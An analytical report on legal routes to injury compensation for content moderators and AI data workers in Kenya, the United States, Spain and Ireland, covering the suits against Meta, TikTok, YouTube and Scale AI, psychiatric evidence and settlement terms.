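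The research is mixed on whether such services help. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at an international company. Those who used its wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, meaning distress from exposure to other people's suffering, but no less general distress. Forty per cent of all participants thought the service had improved their mental health. Participants who worried about confidentiality were in worse health on every measure. A survey taken at one time cannot establish whether counselling failed or whether the most distressed people were more likely to seek it. But the confidentiality result is a reason to take seriously the complaint from Majorel's Nairobi office that a manager learned what a moderator had told her therapist.

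A negligence claim must generally be filed within three years, although courts can extend the period for someone who did not know the crucial facts. Litigants still dispute which time limit governs a work injury. In a case published by Kenya Law (2026), one side objected that a worker had applied after more than six years, and the worker replied that the injury Act applied instead of the general limitation statute.

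### Safety law and constitutional rights

Kenya's safety statute works mainly through inspections, orders and prosecutions, so it does not entitle a sick worker to a fixed sum, but a breach can support a negligence case. Kenya Law's *Occupational Safety and Health Act* defines "medical surveillance" as a planned programme of periodic examinations. If doctors had examined the moderators when they started and again each year, the court would have evidence of how their health had changed. The moderators have also sued the Director of Occupational Safety and Health Services, the official who would assess their claims under the injury scheme.

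Both groups of moderators suing Meta filed constitutional petitions, which do not require a contract with the client. Kenya's constitution protects dignity and forbids slavery and forced labour, and courts can order compensation for a breach. Petitions have no fixed time limit, although a judge may reject one filed after a long, unexplained delay.

The main risk is that a judge will treat a claim for mental distress damages as a disguised injury claim and apply the exclusivity bar. The moderators can answer that trafficking, forced labour and discrimination are not diseases. Petitioners sometimes combine constitutional and injury claims. One asked the labour court to declare that an employer had violated both the constitution and the right to injury compensation (Kenya Law, 2024).

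A moderator dismissed for mental illness may have another claim. In a December 2024 case against the Central Bank of Kenya (Kenya Law, 2024), the labour court considered an employer's duty to assess and accommodate a mental illness before dismissing someone for it. According to Oraro's *Navigating Mental Health in the Workplace*, this and other recent rulings impose a substantive duty to do so. Because this claim concerns the dismissal, the worker would not have to prove that the job caused the illness.

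| Route | Time limit | Can it reach the client? | Result for the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work Injury Benefits Act | Twelve months, generally from diagnosis for a disease | Only if the client counts as an employer or principal | A sum under the formula, plus medical expenses |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | No individual compensation claim to lodge | Possibly, if the client occupies the workplace | Safer conditions, or evidence for a lawsuit |
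| Negligence | Generally three years | Yes, unless the client counts as the employer | Damages based on the actual loss |
| Constitutional petition | None fixed, but delay can defeat it | Yes | Declarations, orders and compensation set by the judge |

### The assessments of 144 moderators

The main medical evidence in the Kenyan litigation comes from Dr Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. Of the 185 moderators in the claim, 144 volunteered for an assessment, according to RNZ (2024). Kanyanya examined them about a year after they stopped moderating. The reports reached the court on 4 December 2024 (CNN, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators*).

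Kanyanya classed 81% of the moderators he assessed, or about 117 people, as having severe or extremely severe PTSD. He also diagnosed generalised anxiety disorder and major depression. At least 40 people were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills. Four had developed an aversion to patterns of small holes after seeing holes in decomposing bodies. He concluded that moderating Facebook was the primary cause of the illnesses.

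In his affidavit, reported in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, he said that many moderators cried during the sessions and seemed to relive what they had seen. They told him they had reviewed graphic content for eight and sometimes ten hours a day. Many came from marginalised areas and had never seen sexual content before they took the job. The Citizen reports that he examined 140 moderators.

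The reliance on volunteers matters less than the fact that everyone in the group was suing. Even if all 41 claimants who stayed away were healthy, the 117 would still be 63% of the 185 claimants. But litigants have a financial reason to report severe symptoms, and moderators who felt well may never have joined the case. Kanyanya also had no comparison group, such as former Sama employees who had done other work, and he met the moderators only after the job had ended.

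Neither Odongo nor The Citizen names the tests Kanyanya used. In the American part of *I've Seen Enough*, five of 19 moderators scored above the PTSD threshold on a questionnaire, but only one met the criteria in a clinical interview. If Kanyanya's figure depends mainly on questionnaires, Meta's experts could argue that it greatly overstates the number of people with the disorder. They would find it harder to dismiss a figure based on full interviews by a senior psychiatrist.

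### Rates of illness among moderators elsewhere

*I've Seen Enough* also surveyed 166 moderators, mostly in Asia and Latin America, and compared its American moderators with 26 data labellers and technical support workers. A third study, *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), followed new moderators for more than a year. It tracked 311 employees of the vendor TaskUs, which offered them resilience training during paid working time.

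| Study | Sample | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanyanya's assessments | 144 of 185 litigants in Kenya | 81% had severe or extremely severe PTSD | All were suing, and there was no comparison group |
| *I've Seen Enough*, international | 166 moderators | 25.9% had probable PTSD and 48.5% probable depression | Questionnaires only |
| *I've Seen Enough*, United States | 19 moderators and 26 other workers | In interviews, one moderator had current PTSD and three had a current mood disorder; none of the others had either | Very small, and nobody was assessed before starting the job |
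| Spence and DeMarco | 160 of about 200 moderators at one company | 24.4% had moderate to severe distress, and 33.75% scored above a threshold for depression | The survey did not diagnose PTSD |
| Savio and colleagues | 311 moderators at TaskUs | On a scale from 10 to 50, average secondary trauma was 21.1 in the first three months and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months | TaskUs employees ran the study, and only 131 people were in the last round |

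None of the other studies comes close to 81%. Differences in who took part may explain some of the gap. An earlier anonymous online survey found moderate to severe distress in 34.6% of moderators. Spence and DeMarco reached about 80% of one workforce and found it in 24.4%, although their participants were also younger and had done the job for less time.

Part of the gap may also be real. The international moderators in *I've Seen Enough* spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material, and the Americans spent under five. Hours did not clearly predict illness in these samples, but few people spent long enough on such material to test this well. Spence and DeMarco found more distress and secondary trauma among people exposed daily than among those exposed weekly or less often. If the Nairobi moderators watched graphic posts for eight to ten hours a day, a higher rate would not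 be surprising.

The TaskUs study is the companies' best evidence. It suggests that many people can do this work for a year without a measurable rise in secondary trauma, although burnout rose slightly and resilience fell. But TaskUs screens applicants before hiring them and discusses the content with them, and people who left the company because they were ill would have dropped out of the results. The study also had no untrained comparison group, so it cannot show that the training protected anyone. It is also weak evidence about a workplace where recruits thought they were taking an ordinary office job.

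There is less evidence about AI data workers than about content moderators. *When Testing AI Tests Us* likens moderators to red-teamers, who try to make AI models produce harmful material and then document the output. Red-teamers also have to think up the harmful requests, so studies of people who only review posts may not capture all the strain of red-teaming.

### Proving that the work was the cause

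In a civil case, a moderator has to show that the work more likely than not caused or worsened the illness. Group rates can help with this if a suitable comparison exists. Let *r* be the rate of illness among moderators and *b* the rate among similar people who never did the work. If moderation never prevents the illness, the share of ill moderators who would have been well without it is

(*r* − *b*) / *r*

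In the American study, questionnaires indicated probable PTSD in 26% of moderators and 15% of the other workers, so about 41% of the moderators' cases would be attributable to the work. That would fall short of the legal standard of more than one half, but the sample is too small to draw a conclusion from the difference. With Kanyanya's figure of 81%, the attributable share exceeds one half unless more than 40% of similar people would have had severe PTSD anyway.

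A rate that high is implausible for most young Kenyans, but less so for migrants who had fled war or torture, such as Wabe, the Ethiopian moderator Coda Story profiled. The figure is therefore most useful to moderators with no earlier trauma. The calculation also depends on the 81% being accurate, which Meta would dispute. It doesn't account for job loss, unpaid wages and years of litigation, which could all have affected the moderators' health by the time Kanyanya saw them.

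An earlier trauma does not necessarily defeat a claim. Under a long-standing common law rule, a negligent defendant must compensate an unusually vulnerable person for all the harm it caused, but not for illness that already existed. Under the injury scheme, the doctor may take another disease into account if that is fair. The Director may refuse compensation if the worker lied to the employer about a serious earlier disease that caused or aggravated the disability. Vendors that ask applicants about their mental health could use the answers to keep vulnerable people away from the work or to contest later claims.

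The court would need evidence of when each moderator's symptoms began, what that moderator had watched and how well they had functioned before. Records from SRT, the Meta system that logged each moderator's work, could show which posts they viewed and when. Confidentiality agreements make medical evidence harder to gather. Odongo reports that some moderators believed they could not tell even a therapist what was causing their symptoms.

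### What the older group is asking for

After the Court of Appeal let the case against Meta continue, the moderators amended their petition and specified the amounts they were claiming. They want 50 million shillings each for mental distress, 20 million for forced labour and unfair labour practices, and 10 million in aggravated damages for discrimination. The Citizen gives the total as 25.9 billion shillings.

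The published figures are not fully consistent. The three sums come to 80 million shillings a person, but 25.9 billion is 140 million for each of 185 people. The Citizen mentions 140 million only as the migrant workers' claim. At about 129 shillings to the dollar, the 25.9 billion total is around $200 million, one-eighth of the $1.6 billion in TechCabal's headline. The migrant workers also want the court to declare that the companies trafficked them for forced labour. They say they entered Kenya on business visas and had to share dormitories with strangers, including people of the opposite sex.

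These figures are what the claimants ask for, and judges often award much less. The choice of law still matters a great deal, because the 50 million shillings claimed for mental distress is nearly nine times the most that the hypothetical moderator on 60,000 shillings a month could receive under the injury scheme's basic formula.

The discrimination claim compares pay of $2.20 an hour in Kenya with $18 to $20 in Europe and the United States. The companies could answer that $2.20 was well above the $1.52 minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, which is a reasonable defence to a complaint of low pay by local standards. Most multinational companies also pay different wages in different countries, so discrimination may be the weakest part of the claim. But good local pay would not excuse a failure to protect workers' health.

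The claimants also say their medical cover was inadequate. Muthoni reports that it was about 50,000 shillings for most moderators and 75,000 for some, while Sama told the court in 2023 that inpatient cover alone was 1 million. The insurance policies should settle the disagreement.

### The suit over AI training and smart glasses

The suit that 30 former workers brought in August 2026 concerns AI data work as well as moderation. MAE, the worker whose account Muthoni gives in most detail, says he labelled and transcribed images, audio and video for Meta. He says everything on his screen on the first day was sexual, although his job description had not mentioned sexual material. When he protested, he had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. He alleges that the material included sexual and violent content involving children aged 13 to 18.

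Some of the work involved footage from the cameras in Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. MAE says workers on a project called "live AI" watched bombings, gunfights and a strangling as they happened. If he is right, the project combined the unpredictability of live moderation with the volume of data labelling. Meta could have foreseen that cameras on many people's faces would sometimes record violence or sex, even though it could not have known what each wearer would film. A court could ask whether software checked the footage before workers saw it.

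The documents filed with the suit include a work schedule with seven hours of work, 46 minutes for breaks and 28 minutes for wellbeing. By 14 January 2026, working time was to rise to eight hours and 26 minutes and break time was to fall to 30 minutes. The claimants also filed what appears to be a manual for training the AI, with instructions to prefer answers that would help a human user. If Meta wrote the manual, it would be evidence that the company controlled the work.

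After information about the project leaked, Sama told staff not to speak to journalists. MAE lost his job on 30 April 2026 and says the redundancy was meant to frustrate the workers' complaints. Meta ended its contract with Sama that month, which gives the companies another explanation for the redundancy.

The claimants want the court to cancel the non-disclosure agreement, declare that Meta and Sama violated their rights, and award them 3.6 billion shillings, or 100 million each. But 30 claimants at 100 million each would receive 3 billion, so either the total or the number of claimants is wrong. Odongo attributes the 3.6 billion claim to almost 190 moderators, apparently confusing this suit with the older one.

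Muthoni's account mentions no psychiatric assessments like Kanyanya's. The claimants may not need them to prove forced labour or an unlawful secrecy agreement, but they would need medical evidence to recover much for illness. They went to court about three months after MAE's dismissal, so those with a recent diagnosis might still be in time for the injury scheme, but it would pay them little. Odongo reports wages of about 21,000 shillings a month, for which the basic formula would give only about 2 million shillings even for total permanent disablement.

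In November 2026, the Oversight Lab issued a statement supporting the workers, titled *How Kenya Is Paying for Meta's Unlawful Behaviour*. Ngugi reports that the Lab called for compensation, investigations into the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing, and argued that the present model leaves workers pursuing a contractor. The same month, Nabiswa reported in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers were seeking accountability for conditions they called exploitative.

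A draft bill from Kenya's Ministry of Labour (2024) would create a compensation fund to determine payments to injured workers. If the fund also made those payments, a vendor's liquidation would matter less. But workers would still have to show that the scheme covers mental illness, and Meta would pay nothing unless the fund could recover its costs from vendors' clients.

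## Injury claims in the United States

Moderators in the United States usually cannot sue the vendor that employed them, for much the same reason as in Kenya. Several have sued the client instead. Facebook, YouTube and TikTok each settled before trial, so the best guide to the law is a series of early rulings in the TikTok case.

### Why workers sue the client

Every American state has a no-fault workers' compensation scheme, which generally prevents workers from suing their employer over injuries it covers (the exclusivity bar). Texas lets private employers stay out of its scheme, but their workers can then sue them for negligence. The schemes also differ on mental illness. California covers a psychiatric illness if work was its main cause, and usually only if the person had the job for at least six months. Florida generally excludes a mental injury that has no physical cause.

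Florida's exclusion may explain why Debrynna Garrett and 17 others sued not only Facebook but also the vendor Cognizant there, in their *Amended Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*. They could argue that if a scheme pays nothing for an illness, it should not block a lawsuit over that illness.

The bar protects only the employer, but California's courts have largely prevented workers from suing the client as well. In *Privette* (1993), a roofer burned by hot tar sued the owner of the building, and the state's supreme court held that someone who hires a contractor is ordinarily not liable when the contractor's employees are hurt. Judge Vince Chhabria explains the reasons in *Order re Motion to Dismiss* (2023), his ruling in the TikTok case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Earlier courts thought it unfair to let workers get around the compensation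 scheme by suing the hirer. More recently, courts have reasoned that the hirer delegates responsibility for safety to the contractor, who controls how the work is done and normally knows more about doing it safely.

That reasoning suits a roofing firm better than a moderation vendor, because a roofer brings ladders and decides how to carry the tar, while a vendor's staff may have to use the client's software as the client built it.

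California makes an exception for retained control. It comes from *Hooker* (2002), in which a crane operator's widow sued the state transport department. She lost, because the department had only allowed an unsafe practice to continue. In *Sandoval* (2021) the court divided the exception into three elements:

1. The client keeps enough control to limit the contractor's freedom to do the work in its own way.
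2. The client actually uses that control.
3. Its use of that control contributes to the injury.

A client can still inspect the work, stop it, suggest changes or even prescribe them without becoming liable.

### Applying the test to a moderator's software

Reece Young worked for the staffing firm Atrium in Tennessee, and Ashley Velez worked for Telus in Nevada. Both reviewed TikTok videos, some showing violence against children, and said the work had injured them psychologically. They sued TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, in California.

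Judge Chhabria dismissed the plaintiffs' first complaint in *Young v. ByteDance Inc* (2022). They had alleged that TikTok set quotas, watched them work and supplied the software, but he held that a client may do all of this to supervise the results it is paying for. The plaintiffs had also failed to allege that TikTok stopped the vendors from providing the support the plaintiffs wanted.

Seven months later he let a revised complaint go ahead. The moderators now said that TikTok required them to use a program called TCS and had full control over it, including how it displayed videos, so the vendors that employed them could not change it. TikTok had therefore retained control over that part of the work.

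TikTok also used this control. TCS sorted videos into queues, some of which were supposed to contain nothing graphic. It also enforced an accuracy target of up to 95% and flagged breaks of only a couple of minutes. The moderators said the sorting contributed to their injury because it was so inaccurate that graphic videos kept appearing in the supposedly safe queues, leaving them no respite. TikTok replied that merely failing to take a precaution could not count as contributing to harm. Chhabria rejected this because, under *Sandoval*, contributing to harm expressly includes failing to take reasonable precautions with whatever the client controls.

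TikTok's stronger argument was that the vendors could have protected their own staff, since a client that creates a hazard is not liable if the contractor has ample freedom to deal with it. The vendors did offer some counselling, but Chhabria thought California's highest court was unlikely to excuse a client for blocking obvious precautions just because the contractor could treat the harm afterwards. That reasoning is persuasive about counselling, but a vendor might also have shortened shifts or rotated people onto other work. A trial would have had to establish whether TikTok's quotas made those measures impossible.

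The quotas were a closer question, because a vendor could have objected to them. Chhabria let this part of the claim proceed because TikTok imposed the quotas through its own software and they allegedly left moderators too little time for counselling. The claim about the queues was also supported by TikTok's alleged promise that moderators could opt out of child abuse material, since a client that promises a safety measure and negligently fails to provide it can be liable. Chhabria also held that faulty software could count as unsafe equipment, which is a separate exception to *Privette*.

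TikTok argued that both exceptions required a physical injury. Chhabria disagreed, pointing out that California's courts rely on the modern statement of the rule, which no longer mentions physical harm. He added that TikTok had not explained why it should owe no duty to prevent such foreseeable psychological injuries.

The ruling is useful to moderators, but it is one federal trial judge's reading of California law, and he had to assume their allegations were true. He applied California law to work done in Tennessee and Nevada only because neither side asked for another state's law.

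California treats a company that borrows a contractor's employee and directs the details of the work as a "special employer", which the exclusivity bar also protects. A moderator therefore has to prove that the client controlled enough of the work to cause the harm, but not so much that it became a special employer.

Clients that buy labelled data in batches would be harder to sue. They supply the harmful material, but a vendor that arranges its own shifts may have plenty of freedom to limit each worker's exposure to it. A client that set a tight deadline or banned rotating staff would have a weaker defence.

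### Scola v. Facebook

Selena Scola moderated Facebook posts at the company's Silicon Valley offices from June 2017 to March 2018, as an employee of the staffing firm Pro Unlimited. She developed PTSD, and touching a computer mouse or entering a cold building could trigger her symptoms. In September 2018 she sued Facebook and Pro Unlimited in a California state court.

The Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2018) shows how the plaintiff's lawyers worked around the exclusivity bar. They stated that Pro Unlimited was her only employer and accused only Facebook of negligence, based on its retained control. They sought court orders against Pro Unlimited on safety and treatment, but no damages. They also asked for similar orders against Facebook in case the court decided that it was a special employer.

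Scola asked Facebook for a fund to test and treat current and former moderators, rather than damages for her own illness. American courts have used this remedy, known as medical monitoring, mainly for people exposed to toxic substances who may fall ill later. In *Three Brave Content Moderators Take On Facebook On Behalf Of Thousands*, Williams explains that he and Scola's other lawyers chose it to keep the claims out of the workers' compensation system, although medical monitoring cases rarely succeed.

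Scola's best evidence of negligence was a 2015 guide to protecting staff who handle images of child sexual abuse, published by the Technology Coalition, an industry group that Facebook had helped to create. The group recommended that staff view disturbing material for no more than four consecutive hours, and it told companies that use vendors to audit the vendors' wellness procedures. Scola argued that Facebook had ignored standards it helped to write. She left some details of her own work out of the complaint because she feared that Facebook would use a non-disclosure agreement against her.

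ZDNet's *Facebook to pay $52 million to former content moderators* reports that Facebook failed to get the case dismissed and that the moderators later dropped Pro Unlimited from it. The two sides exchanged more than 500,000 documents. Williams, a lawyer for the moderators, says that Facebook then asked for settlement talks and suggests that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not want to testify.

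Facebook agreed to a $52 million settlement in May 2020, and the court gave final approval in July 2021. The settlement covered people who had moderated Facebook content in California, Arizona, Texas or Florida between September 2015 and August 2020. PR Newswire's *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators* (2021), an announcement by the moderators' lawyers, gives the number of moderators covered as more than 14,000.

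Each moderator covered by Facebook's $52 million settlement received $1,000, which they could spend on a medical assessment or anything else. Moderators with a diagnosis received another $1,500, and those with several diagnoses at once, such as PTSD and depression, could receive up to $6,000, according to The Verge, as quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Will Pay $52 Million In Settlement With Moderators Who Developed PTSD*. People with a qualifying diagnosis could also claim up to $50,000 in damages for other harm. A medical professional had to certify that the illness resulted "in whole or in part" from moderating for Facebook, according to Top Class Actions' *Facebook moderators $52M class action settlement*. This was much easier than proving causation at trial against Facebook's experts. The payments went out in October 2021, and moderators then had five months to submit a claim.

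Few people could have received close to $50,000. The first payments used at least $14 million, leaving no more than $38 million before legal fees. *I've Seen Enough* reports an international survey in which about a quarter of respondents had probable PTSD. If a quarter of the group had qualified, they would have received less than $11,000 each on average.

Facebook also agreed to require its American vendors to provide sessions with licensed counsellors. It promised changes to its review tools, such as muting videos by default, for 80% of moderators by the end of 2020, according to IPS News' *Facebook will pay $52 million in settlement with moderators who developed PTSD* (2020). These promises covered moderation throughout the United States, including states whose moderators received no settlement money.

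Facebook denied wrongdoing. The court approved the settlement without deciding whether Facebook had retained control over the work or whether that control had made anyone ill.

### The YouTube settlement

The same law firm sued YouTube in September 2020 on behalf of a moderator who used the name Jane Doe. YouTube moved the case to federal court, where Gonzalez Rogers (2021) dismissed the complaint in *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* but allowed Doe to amend it. The two sides instead negotiated and agreed on settlement terms in March 2022. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022) gives those terms, and Edwards (2022) reports the number of moderators and the payment to each.

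| | Facebook | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Total fund | $52 million | $4,269,070 |
| Who was covered | More than 14,000 moderators in four states | About 1,300 vendor moderators across the United States |
| Fund per person before costs | About $3,700 | About $3,300 |
| Payment | $1,000, and more with a diagnosis | $2,079, with no diagnosis needed |
| Changes at work | Licensed counsellors and new review tools | Licensed counsellors, monthly peer support groups and limits on enforcing secrecy agreements |
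| Liability | Denied | Denied |

The funds were similar in size per person covered, even though Doe's complaint had been dismissed and Scola's had survived. Equal payments are cheap to administer and don't require people to prove an illness. But they give a severely ill moderator the same $2,079 as a healthy one. They also give companies less reason to prevent illness, because under this formula YouTube would have paid just as much if fewer moderators had fallen ill.

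The term on non-disclosure agreements could matter more to some workers than the money. YouTube agreed not to enforce these agreements against moderators who described their work in confidence to someone such as a doctor or lawyer, if they believed in good faith that their wellbeing or legal rights required it.

Williams says the court preliminarily approved the settlement in 2022, and he values the workplace changes at about $3.9 million. As in Facebook's case, no court decided whether the client was liable.

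### Arbitration and the end of the TikTok case

Many American employment contracts contain an arbitration clause, which requires workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. These clauses often rule out group claims, and a moderator may struggle to find a lawyer willing to fight a large company over one person's claim. An arbitrator can award damages, but the hearing is usually confidential and the decision does not bind courts in later cases.

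Velez had signed such an arbitration clause with Telus. TikTok was not a party to that contract, but it asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration if it would not dismiss the case. In October 2023 Chhabria agreed to arbitration for Velez, according to Courthouse News' *TikTok wins bid to force arbitration in class action over workplace harms*. He relied on equitable estoppel, a rule that can stop people from basing a claim on a contractual relationship while avoiding the contract's terms. Because Velez was complaining about her working conditions at Telus, he thought she should not be able to escape the clause by suing only TikTok.

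Chhabria reasoned that Velez could have sued Telus on essentially the same facts, in which case the clause would have applied. But workers' compensation would probably have barred a negligence claim against Telus. A client can thus benefit from a vendor's arbitration clause even when the worker had little chance of successfully suing the vendor. Relying on retained control also has a drawback for workers, because a closer link between TikTok's decisions and Velez's job at Telus strengthens the argument for applying the Telus contract.

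Young's claim stayed in court, and he sought to represent other moderators in a class action. Chhabria (2024) noted in *Order Denying Motion to Deny Class Certification* that excluding moderators with arbitration agreements would shrink the proposed class by about two-thirds, from roughly 12,600 people to between 4,100 and 4,300.

In February 2025 the judge refused to certify even a smaller class. Young no longer worked as a moderator, so he lacked standing to seek some of the remedies, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Content Moderator Denied Class Status in Mental Harm Case* (2025). A former moderator would not benefit from an order to make the software safer. Courts sometimes relax this rule when nobody stays in a job long enough to finish a lawsuit, but Young had not produced evidence of that, according to Mealey's' *Class Certification Denied In Moderator Suit Against TikTok For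 Lack Of Standing* (2025).

Chhabria also doubted that he could answer some of the main questions for everyone at once. Eslinger (2025) reports in *TikTok Moderators Alleging Harm Face Uphill Cert. Battle* that Chhabria had suggested at the hearing that the moderators' circumstances might differ too much. A court could examine the sorting software once for the whole group, but the moderators had watched different videos and had different medical histories. These differences are less of an obstacle in a settlement, because the client has agreed to pay and no judge has to try thousands of individual claims.

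Young settled with TikTok in August 2025 on undisclosed terms, and Chhabria dismissed the case without prejudice, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator* (2025). The other moderators received nothing from the settlement but could still bring their own claims, unless the filing deadline had passed or an arbitration clause prevented it.

### Freelancers who train AI

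The main American suits over AI data work target the vendor. Scale AI supplies training data to companies such as Alphabet and Meta, and recruits many workers as independent contractors through its Outlier division. In *Schuster v. Scale AI*, some of these workers allege that violent and disturbing tasks gave them depression, anxiety and PTSD. They also claim "moral injury", the distress of taking part in something that violates one's values. The case was still before a federal court in California when Epstein Becker Green's *Tasked with Troubling Content* analysed it.

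Other suits are about pay. Steve McKinney sued Scale AI in a San Francisco court in December 2024. Scale allegedly promised $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to reduce what it paid, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) reports that McKinney also says workers had too little time to write safety data, such as model answers to questions about self-harm and violence. His lawyers, the Clarkson Law Firm, brought a second class action in May 2025 against Surge AI, another supplier of training data.

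Much of what these workers can claim depends on whether they are employees or contractors. California employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime, breaks and repayment of business expenses, while genuine contractors are not. State law generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: that it does not control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent business of the same kind. Scale would probably have most trouble proving the second, since its business is producing training data. In Clarkson Law Firm's *Scale AI Misclassifies Workers*, McKinney's lawyers also describe rigid control and unpaid training.

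Genuine freelancers have no workers' compensation, so the exclusivity bar does not stop them from suing over an injury. But California applies *Privette* to independent contractors who are injured themselves, so they would probably have to prove that Scale retained control over the work and that this control contributed to their illness.

If a court decided that the workers were employees, Scale could invoke the workers' compensation exclusivity bar, but only if it had insured them under the state's scheme. Companies usually do not buy this insurance for people they treat as freelancers. California lets employees sue an uninsured employer for damages and presumes that the employer was negligent. Proving misclassification could therefore strengthen an injury claim against Scale, although in Kenya a claim could be weakened by proof that Meta was the employer.

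Arbitration may stop courts from deciding these points. Online platforms commonly put an arbitration clause in the terms workers accept when they open an account. A platform is a party to those terms, so it does not need the estoppel argument that TikTok used. A California worker bound by such a clause can still seek some wage penalties on the state's behalf, but these would not be compensation for PTSD.

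### What this means for workers abroad

Scola's group received its first payments about three years after she sued. The moderators in Nairobi have waited longer and received no damages. The American settlements covered only work in the United States, and moderators elsewhere cannot use them as precedents because neither client admitted liability.

The pay suits may leave out foreign freelancers too. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, a man in Brighton, England, who saw an advertisement for work at Outlier in December 2024. California's wage laws mainly protect people who work in California, so someone in his position would normally have to rely on British law. In 2023, Chhabria similarly dismissed the moderators' claim under California's unfair competition statute because they had worked and suffered harm in other states, even though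 TikTok allegedly oversaw the work from California.

A moderator in Nairobi could try to sue Meta for negligence in California, where its assets are. Meta would probably ask the judge to apply Kenyan law, or to dismiss the case because Kenya is a more suitable place to hear it. American judges often dismiss a case on that ground only if the defendant agrees to accept the foreign court's jurisdiction. Under that condition, Meta would have to drop its main objection in Nairobi, that Kenyan courts have no jurisdiction over it.

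American courts could also help moderators who sue abroad, because a federal statute allows a judge to order a company based in the judge's district to hand over documents for use in a foreign lawsuit. Kenyan moderators could ask for Meta's software logs and its contract with Sama's parent company. The judge can refuse, and Meta could object that the request was too broad or that the Kenyan court should decide what evidence it needs.

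## Injury claims in Spain and Ireland

In January 2024 a judge in Barcelona found that reviewing violent posts had made a particular moderator ill, a finding no court had made in the Kenyan or American cases. The dispute was about social security, so the judge did not have to decide whether anyone was at fault. Moderators in Ireland are suing for negligence, so they have to prove fault as well as illness. Some of them spent years arguing about which companies they could sue in Dublin.

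### What a work accident changes in Spain

Spain's social security system classifies the cause of an employee's sick leave as either common or work-related. For a common illness, the standard benefit is nothing for the first three days, 60% of the pay used to calculate the worker's social security contributions from day 4 to day 20, and 75% from day 21. For a work accident, it is 75% from the day after the accident. Many collective agreements add to these amounts.

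A worker on €60 a day would receive €1,062 for 30 days of leave with a common illness and €1,350 for the same leave after a work accident. The €288 difference does not grow with a longer absence, because the rates are the same from day 21. The employer pays the benefit for a common illness from day 4 to day 15, while an insurer normally pays from the start after a work accident. Classifying the leave as a work accident can therefore save the employer money on sick pay.

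Employers have other reasons to resist it. If a breach of safety rules caused the harm, the authorities can add a surcharge of 30% to 50% to the worker's benefits. The employer at fault must pay the surcharge itself, and Spanish law voids any insurance policy or contract that would pass the cost to someone else. On the same daily pay, a worker on leave for 21 months would receive about €28,900 in benefits, and the surcharge would add about €8,700 to €14,400.

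Spain has no exclusivity bar, so the worker can also sue for losses that the benefits do not cover. In a lawsuit over a work accident, the companies responsible for safety have to prove that they took the necessary precautions. Classification as a work accident is therefore worth much more to a sick moderator than the extra sick pay.

### The Barcelona judgment

The moderator, called Leandro in the published judgment, joined CCC Barcelona Digital Services in September 2018, when he was about 21. CCC belonged to Telus and moderated content for Meta. According to the Barcelona labour court's judgment, *Sentencia Nº 13/2024* (Juzgado de lo Social nº 28 de Barcelona, 2024), CCC moved him to a "high priority" queue of terrorism, suicide, torture and beheadings. He had to watch each scene in full, several times, to make sure he was applying the right policy.

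He was on sick leave from May 2019 until February 2021. He had panic attacks, isolated himself at home, woke at night and had an intense fear of death. A public psychiatrist later diagnosed PTSD, panic disorder with agoraphobia and a severe obsessive disorder.

Social security first treated Leandro's condition as a common illness. He asked it to reconsider in August 2020, and in June 2022 it ruled that the condition was a work accident. It made the insurer Asepeyo responsible for his sick pay and the public health service for his treatment. CCC then sued the social security authorities, Asepeyo and Leandro himself to reverse the decision.

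CCC asked the court to keep Asepeyo responsible for sick pay even if the illness was common rather than work-related, so the company did not stand to lose money on sick pay. The Labour Inspectorate had proposed a penalty for a serious breach of safety rules, and a surcharge if the illness was found to be work-related. Eurogip's *Spain recognition as an occupational injury of stress* reports that the Inspectorate fined the company more than €40,000 for failing to assess and prevent psychological risks. It also cites a newspaper investigation that found that up to a quarter of the 2,000 workers were on sick leave, mostly for mental health problems.

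Spanish law calls an illness like Leandro's an "accident" because the official list of occupational diseases is closed and includes no illness caused by psychological risks at work (Igartua Miró, 2024, *Síndrome de burnout de moderador de contenidos en línea*). An unlisted disease can count as a work accident only if the worker proves that the job was its exclusive cause. Kenya's injury scheme, by comparison, covers any disease that arose from the employment.

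Judge Jesús Fuertes Bertolin first asked whether the work could cause such a disorder. CCC recognised the danger in its risk assessments, as did its parent group on its website and the EU's workplace safety agency in a report. The judge found that the risk came from the pace of work, the workload and the need to hide emotions, as well as the videos. He then asked whether anything else could have caused the illness. He found no other cause in the evidence, and CCC had not suggested one when it filed the case.

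CCC's medical expert suggested that Leandro's illness had another cause, since he had needed psychological help at 16 and a record from February 2019 listed an anxiety syndrome with agoraphobia in his history. The expert also argued that Leandro had worked for almost nine months before falling ill (it was under eight), and that none of the company's 22 work accidents in 2019 involved psychological harm. The accident figures prove little, because a company that treats mental illness as a common illness will not record it as an accident.

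Leandro's medical history is a stronger objection when the job has to be the only cause, although the February 2019 record dates from after he started work there. The judge preferred the evidence of Leandro's forensic psychiatrist, who found no earlier psychiatric illness and called the job the "sole, exclusive" trigger. But the judge did not explain in the judgment why the help Leandro needed at 16 made no difference.

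Igartua Miró welcomes the outcome but criticises the legal test, because most mental illnesses have several causes. She would instead ask whether work was the predominant cause. Until the law changes, a moderator with documented earlier trauma could lose a case much like Leandro's. She also warns that the 22 months social security took to decide could discourage other workers from applying.

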